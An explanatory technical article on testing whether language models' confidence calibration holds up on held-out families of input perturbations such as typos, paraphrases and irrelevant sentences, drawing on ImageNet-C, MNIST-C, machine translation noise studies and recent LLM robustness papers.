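# Testing whether calibrated confidence survives unseen perturbations: held-out families and worst-case measures

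## Calibration, perturbation families and the held-out design

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that turn out correct. Confidence is the probability the model gives that an answer is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the idea in numbers: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They write perfect calibration as

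$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

People decide whether to double-check an answer partly by how sure the model sounds, and software that chains several models together uses confidence to decide whether to act or stop. Both need calibration that holds beyond tidy benchmark questions, because real questions contain typos, odd phrasing and stray remarks. Researchers claim that many training methods keep confidence trustworthy on such inputs. Testing that claim requires developing a method on some kinds of input change and measuring its calibration on others.

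Calibration is a different property from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. They also reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures, though they present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Anyone testing how calibration holds up under messy input will therefore usually have to measure it on clean input too.

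### Two sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is 0.9 in both cases. For multiple-choice questions, they can instead use the probability of the answer's letter.

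The other source is stated confidence, where the model is prompted to write down how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any task, and it is the only confidence number available to a user who sees just the text. A model's answer probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

How the tester measures confidence also affects the result. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. This probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset pairs, the change of context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability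 had the lower calibration error.

Rewording a question changes the text before the answer. If the instruction or the answer format changes too, nobody can tell which change moved the confidence. The instruction, the place where the answer starts and the rule for marking answers correct therefore have to be the same for clean and altered questions.

### Expected calibration error

Since a test set holds finitely many answers, nobody can check the definition at every value of $p$. The usual workaround sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, weighted by bin size:

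$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and three bins of equal width hold the results (invented numbers):

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
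|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.12. On average, confidence misses accuracy by 12 percentage points.

The signed confidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average, which ECE does not. Here the gap is 0.69 − 0.61 = +0.08, so the model is overconfident. The gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two.

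The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It should be reported with ECE because a model can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table gave every answer a confidence of 0.61, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would still penalize this failure. ECE depends on the choice of bins, so that choice must also stay fixed throughout a comparison.

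### Perturbations, families and defenses

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Here is one question in four versions, all with the answer 5:05 pm:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Original | A train leaves at 3:40 pm and the trip takes 85 minutes. When does the train arrive? |
| Typo | A trian leaves at 3:40 pm and the trip tkaes 85 minutes. When does the train arive? |
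| Paraphrase | If a train departs at 3:40 pm and travels for 85 minutes, what is its arrival time? |
| Irrelevant sentence | A train leaves at 3:40 pm and the trip takes 85 minutes. The conductor has worked on the line for 12 years. When does the train arrive? |

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the last kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added such sentences to grade-school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of models at the time fell sharply.

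A perturbation family is a set of perturbations produced by the same kind of mechanism. Character noise, for example, includes swapped and dropped letters, and paraphrase includes changes in word order and vocabulary. The boundaries between families are a matter of judgment. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalog, sorts 68 text perturbations into 11 families, while *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses four broad groups.

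Models react very differently to different families of perturbation. Romanou and colleagues recorded the largest accuracy drop within each family, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to word-level changes, such as typos and merged words, and 0.4 to paraphrase. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to word-level changes and 5.7 to paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing to paraphrase but 21.6 points to padding (extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt). Resistance to one family is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another. These figures measure accuracy, and calibration can behave differently.

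If typos lower the accuracy of the model in the ECE example from 0.61 to 0.50 while its mean confidence stays at 0.69, the signed gap grows from +0.08 to +0.19. ECE is never smaller than the size of the signed gap, so it is now at least 0.19. The model could have stayed calibrated either by maintaining its accuracy or by becoming less confident as its accuracy fell.

Accuracy can also fall without a clear change in calibration. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of characters cut a small model's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it judged how two sentences relate. ECE rose by 0.030, but the 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.09, so calibration may not have worsened.

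Severity is the strength of a perturbation, such as the share of characters that a typo generator alters. Each combination of family and severity is a cell, which the tester scores as a separate test set.

A defense is any training or recalibration method meant to keep confidence calibrated on perturbed inputs. Temperature scaling is about the simplest. It divides the model's output scores by one fitted number before they become probabilities. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they explicitly assumed that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. Perturbed inputs break that assumption. The most important distinction in the design is therefore between seen families, which the builders of a defense used in training or tuning, and held-out families, which they used in neither. If a team trains on typos and tunes its settings on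 paraphrases, both families count as seen.

### ImageNet-C, the pattern for the design

The design comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that served for years as the standard test of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to its validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

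| Group | Test corruptions | Extra type for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 cells. The lightest versions are barely visible, while the heaviest can make an image very hard to recognize.

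Researchers train a classifier on the ordinary ImageNet training set and any other data they like, except the test corruptions. They may use standard augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. The original paper discourages training on the test corruptions because fitting those types directly "would cause researchers to overestimate a model's robustness", and it asks anyone who does so to state it clearly. The four extra types exist for the same reason, so that researchers can tune a method on corrupted images without using the 15 test types.

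For scoring, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second version, the relative score, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. The two can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7, much better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative score was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Most of its advantage on corrupted images came from its lower error on clean ones. A calibration test has the same ambiguity, so it needs the clean ECE next to the perturbed one.

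ImageNet-C measured error rates. Later the same year, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) applied the held-out rule to *AugMix*, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images, and scored calibration as well. They removed contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and a masking operation from the list of alterations because these overlapped with the test corruptions, and they used no noise or blur. They applied the same rule to a rival method that normally adds Gaussian noise to patches of an image. Because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, they substituted uniform noise.

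Part of their evaluation used CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart of ImageNet-C. It applies the same 15 corruption types, at the same five severities, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 types because it includes the four extra ones. Papers that report "CIFAR-10-C" results may therefore average over different sets of corruptions.

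The original rule excludes individual perturbation types but not whole families, so it permits substituting uniform for Gaussian noise. Both add random values to pixels, so a network trained with one has already been exposed to the noise family when it is tested on the other. The extra validation types have the same weakness, since each comes from a group that also appears in the test. A claim about unseen families requires a stricter rule, and later image benchmarks with deliberately dissimilar corruptions partly meet that need.

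### What carries over to text

Most of ImageNet-C's structure transfers directly to a text benchmark, which can have families, severities, a clean version of every question and a rule about what the builders of a defense may use. As in ImageNet-C, the same items appear in every cell, so differences between cells come from the perturbation rather than from harder questions.

Severity is less straightforward, because some perturbations have no natural scale. Experimenters can adjust the variance of noise or the quality setting of JPEG compression in even steps. They can grade typos roughly by the share of characters altered. Paraphrase has no comparable measure, so they have to build the levels by hand. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) does this for French, with three kinds of variation at two nested intensities each, and finds that both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities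 decline as intensity rises.

A small edit to a text can change the right answer, which is a harder problem. Fog in a photo may hide a dog, but the correct label is still "dog". In the train question, swapping two neighboring characters turns 3:40 into 3:04, which changes the correct arrival time to 4:29. Changes like this probably explain a result in *Unsure but Certain* (2026), where one model solved 76.5% of grade-school math problems containing real human typos that left the numerals alone, but only 37% when a program transposed characters. The two kinds of noise may differ in other ways too.

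Word substitution is just as risky. In one example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, an attack turned a negative review into a positive one by replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

Such errors make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 short-answer questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 90 right. A faulty perturbation then changes the true answer to ten of them, and the model answers the new versions as accurately as the originals, with the same confidence. Scored against the old answer key, the model gets about 81 right, because it matches the key on nine in ten of the untouched questions and on none of the altered ones. The tester would record overconfidence of 0.09, although the model is perfectly calibrated against the true answers.

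Text perturbations therefore need checking, and one kind of check tests whether an edit preserves the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that human judges rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that it does, and that an edit pass only with an average of at least 4. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters judged word substitutions made by attack algorithms and, for every attack in the study, tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning.

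The other check is whether the perturbation preserves the answer. Romanou and colleagues accept a perturbation if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. By that criterion, 99.8% of the cases they had judged kept all crucial information.

For testing calibration, whether a perturbation preserves the correct answer is a better criterion than whether it preserves the full meaning, because the score depends on the meaning only through the answer key. When Tran had a language model judge whether perturbed texts kept their meaning, formatting changes scored 1.00 and word-level noise 0.74. The family that puts a persona or an emotional appeal before the question scored low, because the judge reasonably read the result as a different message. But the added text doesn't change the correct answer to a question such as what the capital of France is. An irrelevant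 sentence would fail a strict test of meaning for the same reason, but it is a good perturbation because it leaves the answer unchanged.

*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that covers both text and images, requires more human review for text edits than for common image corruptions. Two outside language models must first each recover the correct answer from the perturbed task. People then review every text edit, but for common image corruptions they only check that the relevant details are still readable. The model filter discards perturbed questions that the two models fail, some of which may have been fair but hard.

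### The evaluation, step by step

1. Fix the model, the questions, the source of confidence and the exact prompt that elicits it.
2. Choose perturbation families and severities, and check that the correct answers survive.
3. Assign each family to training, tuning or testing before building anything.
4. Build the defense on the training families and choose its settings on the tuning families.
5. Score the clean questions and every held-out cell: accuracy, signed confidence gap, ECE and Brier score.
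6. Report average, per-severity and worst-family ECE, with their sampling error.
7. If the claim extends to attackers, search for the most harmful allowed perturbation of each question.
8. Run the undefended model and simple recalibration through the same cells, and compare.

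## Why tests on seen perturbations overstate a defense

A defense trained on typos learns some skills that help with noisy input in general and some that help only with typos. Only the general skills help when a user rewords a question instead of misspelling it. A test on more typos measures both kinds of skill together, so its score overestimates how well the defense will handle other kinds of perturbation.

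### What training controls

Suppose a team trains a model on a set $S$ of seen families. Training searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on those families small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{f \in S} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, \ell(\theta;\, T_f(x),\, y) \,\big].$$

Here $T_f(x)$ is the question $x$ after a perturbation from family $f$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the correct answer $y$ more probability. The expression includes only families in $S$. Many values of $\theta$ can make it equally small, but models with those values may behave very differently on a paraphrase. The values that training finds depend partly on chance and partly on the model's design and earlier training.

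Typos create patterns that rarely occur in clean text, such as the letter sequence in "trian". An easy way for a model to reduce its loss on misspelled questions is to detect these patterns and lower its confidence whenever they appear. It could also learn a more general rule, such as lowering its confidence whenever a question is hard to interpret. Tests on typos may not distinguish between the two solutions.

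Take a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under typos and under paraphrase alike, while its mean confidence stays at 0.80 (invented numbers, with overconfidence in every bin):

| Defense | Confidence on typos (seen) | ECE on typos | Confidence on paraphrases (held out) | ECE on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Detects the marks of typos | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
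| Detects hard-to-interpret questions | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

A test on typos gives both defenses the same excellent score, although one of them does nothing for paraphrases.

Training can tie a model's confidence to one kind of noise. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to repair corrupted sequences. One only hides tokens during training, while the other also replaces some with random tokens. When a tenth of the digits in a test sequence were corrupted at random, the first model's mean confidence was about 8 times higher on clean digits than on corrupted ones. For the second model, the ratio exceeded 10,000. The second model had trained on the kind of noise used in this test, so the result doesn't show how its confidence would respond to another kind.

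*Unsure but Certain* reports a result close to the pure shortcut. A small classifier learned to tell noisy prompts from clean ones by reading a language model's internal states. When its output was used as a confidence score on math problems with swapped characters, the ECE was 0.012, compared with 0.610 for the language model's own confidence. Yet the score was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Presumably it was almost the same on every noisy prompt and happened to be close to the model's accuracy of 0.372. Such a score is calibrated only while accuracy stays near that value. On real human typos, where the same model's accuracy was 0.765, the same score would have been about 0.39 too low.

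### Overconfidence as a subtraction

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE takes a very simple form. Mean confidence is then at least as high as accuracy in each bin, so the absolute value in the ECE formula changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The last step works because the weighted bin averages add up to the overall averages, which makes ECE equal to the signed confidence gap. If the two are equal on both clean and perturbed inputs, the rise in ECE equals the accuracy lost minus the confidence lost.

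*Unsure but Certain* provides a check. Its main subject is LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully hidden answer and fills in the positions over several steps, generally the most certain ones first. The model answered the same 400 grade-school math problems with and without character swaps:

| Measure | Clean | Swapped characters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 | −0.187 |
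| Mean confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 | −0.006 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.428 | 0.609 | +0.181 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 | +0.182 |

The last two rows agree up to rounding. The model lost a third of its accuracy but almost none of its confidence, so its calibration error rose by nearly as much as its accuracy fell.

Llama 3 8B, which writes from left to right rather than by diffusion, was also overconfident on the same noisy problems. Its accuracy was 0.315, but its mean confidence was 0.891 (0.901 on right answers and 0.887 on wrong ones). The difference, 0.576, equals its ECE.

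Some of LLaDA's lost accuracy may come from faulty perturbations, since the swaps left every number intact in only 46% of the prompts. A second language model checked whether the numbers and the question were preserved, and it approved 28% of the prompts. LLaDA's accuracy on those was 0.333, slightly lower than on the full set, which suggests that altered questions don't explain the drop. But the approved set has only 114 prompts, and the two checks rarely agreed on which prompts were intact.

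Recalibration looks like a strong remedy if the tester reports only ECE. Temperature scaling reduced LLaDA's ECE on the swapped problems from 0.610 to 0.133, but the ranking score stayed at 0.575. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Recalibration therefore would not have helped a user decide which answers to double-check.

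The temperature also reached the limit of the range the experimenters searched, which flattened the confidence scores. Because ECE is never smaller than the signed gap, mean confidence after scaling was at most 0.372 + 0.133 = 0.505. Confidence on clean prompts would probably be similar, since it was only 0.006 higher before scaling. The model gets 56% of the clean prompts right, so it would then be underconfident on them.

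How far a classifier's confidence falls depends on the kind of change in its inputs as well as on how much accuracy it loses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories and tested them on subtypes not seen in training, such as a new species within a known order. They then corrupted images of the seen subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on the unseen ones. Averaged over four datasets, a ResNet-50's confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes.

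On their largest dataset, accuracy fell by about 30 points both under corruption and on new subtypes. Confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption and by 10.8 on new subtypes, so the signed gap between confidence and accuracy grew by roughly 12 points under corruption and 19 on new subtypes. A new subtype replaces the object instead of altering the picture, so it is not a perturbation. The comparison is still relevant to text, where a paraphrase may lower accuracy without making the input look damaged, as a typo does. Recalibration tuned on familiar subtypes reduced the difference in ECE between familiar and new subtypes but did not eliminate it.

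Models can also be overconfident when the damage to their inputs is visible. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts several inputs to the same question. When two inputs were corrupted, average accuracy fell to about 61%, but mean confidence remained at 78% or higher in all eight models with token probabilities.

### Leaving one corruption out

Some older experiments measured the overstatement directly by comparing models trained with and without the tested perturbation. They measured accuracy or translation quality in models much smaller than today's, so their exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

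The clearest one comes from Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. They began with 31 corruptions and a small network trained on clean digits. For each corruption, they fine-tuned the network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out. They also fine-tuned it on all 31. Average accuracy on the corrupted digits was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
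| Clean digits only | 90.4% |
| All corruptions except the tested one | 91.7% |
| All 31 corruptions | 98.0% |

Training on every corruption, including the tested one, appears to gain 7.6 points. The gain falls to 1.3 points when the tested corruption is left out of training. A tester who saw only the last row would therefore overestimate the improvement on a new corruption about sixfold.

The average also hides a wide spread. Mu and Gilmer give separate results for the 15 corruptions that they chose for the final benchmark, including these:

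| Tested corruption | Clean training | All others | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (shifting the digit) | 56.33 | 87.39 | 96.88 |
| Edge outlines only | 67.17 | 73.98 | 95.72 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 96.57 | 96.38 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 94.99 | 97.75 |
| Scaling | 96.01 | 85.40 | 97.54 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | 98.21 |

Training on the other corruptions recovered most of the loss on shifted digits, and on fog it did as well as training on all 31. But it made the network worse on 6 of the 15 corruptions, and nearly tripled the error rate on the stripe. The average gain came entirely from shifted digits. Accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell by an average of 0.6 points. These differences don't show up after training on all 31, when accuracy is above 95% on every corruption in the table.

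Leaving out one corruption is also a mild test, because similar corruptions can remain in the training set. When Mu and Gilmer left out the zigzag, for instance, the network still trained on straight and dotted lines. But training on similar corruptions doesn't guarantee success. The network tested on scaled digits had trained on shifted, rotated and sheared ones, and still lost more than 10 points.

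### Transfer between kinds of spelling noise

For text, Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on one kind of noise and tested them on the others. Their French-to-English results, for a network that builds each word from its characters, form a transfer matrix. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

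| Trained on | Clean | Letter swaps | Full scrambling | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Letter swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scrambling | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambling and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
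| Scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Full scrambling randomly reorders all the letters of a word. Keyboard typos replace one letter with the letter on a neighboring key. The natural errors come from corrections people made on Wikipedia.

Compared with clean training, training on a mixture of scrambling and keyboard typos adds 37.4 points on scrambled text and 30.0 on keyboard typos, but only 1.3 on natural errors. Anyone who tested this model only on its two training noises would think it had nearly solved misspelled input. Training on scrambling alone lowers the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 3.11.

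Robustness does transfer between some kinds of noise in the matrix, depending on how similar they are and which of the two the model was trained on. A model trained on full scrambling translates text with letter swaps almost as well as clean text, scoring 39.46 against 39.53, but a model trained on swaps scores only 2.72 on scrambled text. A swap is a small rearrangement of letters, so a network that has learned to ignore letter order can handle it, while one trained on swaps was trained on only a few of the possible orders.

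The synthetic noises also missed much of the errors people make. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German. They attributed 34% to the sound of the language, such as writing "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% to omitted letters, which none of their synthetic noises produces.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, filled that gap and obtained much better transfer. They left 60% of the training words clean and gave the rest a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. With natural errors injected into the test text at the maximum rate, the scores were:

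| Source language | Clean training | Synthetic noise | Gain | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.49 | 23.34 | 10.85 | 50% |
| French | 11.48 | 19.43 | 7.95 | 28% |
| Czech | 16.64 | 18.91 | 2.27 | 21% |

Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. In German, training on deletions alone gained 4.90 points, more than any other single type of noise, and removing deletions from the full mixture lost 8.38 points. This fits the earlier finding that a third of German errors are omissions.

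So synthetic noise can prepare a model for errors it has never seen, and a tester should not assume that every defense fails outside its training families. But the same training had almost no effect on Reddit posts, which are difficult more because of slang, new words and unusual grammar than because of misspelling. The figures for deletion also come from the natural errors. A team that adds deletion to its training because of those figures has used natural errors to choose its settings, so natural errors count as a seen family for that team.

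### Recent tests with language models

Recent experiments give a less dramatic picture, partly because ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the improvement. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned six base models on programming instructions with character, word or sentence perturbations. On a perturbed version of a standard programming test, the base models solved 6.2% of the problems on average. The average rose to 26.8% after fine-tuning on perturbed instructions and to 26.3% after fine-tuning on clean ones.

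The detailed results for StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, show why the clean comparison is necessary:

| Fine-tuned on | Character test | Word test | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Clean instructions | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character noise | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence changes | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |

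Compared with clean fine-tuning, training on character noise gains 1.3 points on its own family and loses 3.2 and 2.3 points on the other two. The test has 161 problems, so one problem is worth about 0.6 points and most of these differences are too small to rely on. They give no clear evidence of transfer between the three levels, and they also show little overstatement, since the gain on the seen family was small. Transfer seems much stronger when the comparison is with the original model, because the score on the word test rises from 2.9% to 15.2%.

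Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, come closer to calibration because they measured output probabilities. They trained four models on 48 datasets, with several prompt wordings for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. One of the methods they compared, PPCL, adds a penalty when two wordings of the same question produce different probabilities. On validation data from the training tasks, PPCL brought the probabilities closer together than any other method did for both Llama models. That advantage disappeared on the new tasks, where PPCL was the worst of the methods trained on several wordings for the smaller Llama model.

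The tasks and the wordings changed together, so the wordings may not have caused the failure. Sadrieh and Štefánik also didn't tune the strength of the penalty separately for every model, which further limits the conclusion. Giving similar probabilities across wordings doesn't make a model calibrated, since a model that gives a wrong answer with confidence 0.95 under every wording is perfectly consistent.

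The best recent evidence for transfer concerns ranking. *Unsure but Certain* also tests a small classifier that reads the model's internal states over the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. After fitting it on clean and swapped prompts, the experimenters applied it unchanged to other noise:

| Test noise | Ranking score of the model's confidence | Ranking score of the classifier |
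|---|---|---|
| Letter swaps (seen) | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| Inserted characters | 0.652 | 0.759 |
| Deleted words | 0.589 | 0.624 |

Most of the benefit carried over to keyboard typos and insertions, which are character noise like swaps. Word deletion was the only different kind of change, and its gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The classifier does better than the noise detector, perhaps because it reads the answer as well as the question. But it wasn't a general solution, because on a different question set it gained only 0.021 until the experimenters refitted it.

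### From accuracy to calibration

These experiments show that a gain on seen noise may not carry over to unseen perturbations. Most of them do not measure calibration, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. In the MNIST-C experiment, Mu and Gilmer measured only accuracy, which averaged 91.7% on the left-out corruption. If the network's mean confidence there were 0.98, matching its accuracy after training on every corruption, the signed gap would be +0.063. If confidence had fallen to 0.917, the gap would be zero.

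A defense can also raise accuracy while hardly changing confidence. One defense in *Unsure but Certain* trains LLaDA to reproduce its clean-prompt predictions when it reads a prompt with swapped characters. On the swapped problems, accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.405 and ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.581. ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, so confidence had hardly changed. The clean predictions the model learned to copy were already overconfident.

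Calibration could also transfer better than accuracy. A defense might fail to improve a model's accuracy on paraphrases but still lower its confidence on them by the right amount. Poor transfer of accuracy is a reason to test calibration on held-out families, but it doesn't predict the result.

An accuracy experiment becomes a calibration experiment if the tester records a confidence for every answer, which is enough to compute the signed gap, ECE and Brier score in each held-out cell. For translation, the tester must first decide which translations count as correct, because BLEU measures overlap with reference translations and doesn't divide translations into right and wrong. The comparison also needs a model fine-tuned for just as long on clean data. Without it, the tester may credit the perturbations with an improvement that any fine-tuning would have brought.

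## Choosing perturbation families and dividing them into training, tuning and test sets

Rules for holding out perturbations usually go by name, so if the test includes motion blur, nobody may train on motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that excluding the named perturbation isn't enough. They trained several small image classifiers, each on one basic type of alteration, and tested them on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. The classifiers trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the image, did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained on color changes gained nothing. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, which looks like a blur when the copies are slightly shifted.

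The same problem occurs with text. A program that adds typos and a program that imitates scanning errors have different names, but both put wrong characters into words. A team that trains on one and tests on the other follows the rule but tests little that is new.

### Measuring the distance between perturbations

Mintun and colleagues looked for a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on names. They took a network trained with only ordinary augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers it computes just before choosing a category, as a description $\hat{f}(x)$ of an image $x$. To describe a transform $t$, they applied it to a fixed sample of images $\mathbb{D}_S$ and averaged the results:

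$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathbb{D}_S}\big[\hat{f}(t(x))\big].$$

Two transforms are similar if their averages lie close together, even if completely different code produced them.

A training scheme usually draws many transforms at random, so it has no single position in this space. Mintun and colleagues compare it with a test corruption by the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\|, \qquad \mathbb{A} \sim p_a.$$

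Here $p_a$ is the distribution of training transforms, $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample from it, and $p_c$ is the distribution of the test corruption. The formula gives the distance from the average test corruption to the closest training transform in the sample.

Suppose one number describes each transform (the values here are invented). The test corruption averages 10, and the training transforms are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The training average is 3, which is 7 away from the test corruption, but the minimal sample distance is 1. The minimum is the better guide because a network can learn a lot from rare training examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

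To test the measure, they trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic transforms and tested every classifier on CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when both rank the subsets in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was much weaker for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so a large distance doesn't guarantee that a corruption is new to the network.

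### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains part of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike the ones in it. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), to find out:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, each at ten severities.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each with ten of the corruptions at five severities. Every candidate had to be as hard as ImageNet-C for a normally trained classifier, with average error within 1%.
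3. They measured how far each corruption in a candidate was from its nearest neighbor in ImageNet-C, this time using the distance between averages.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance.

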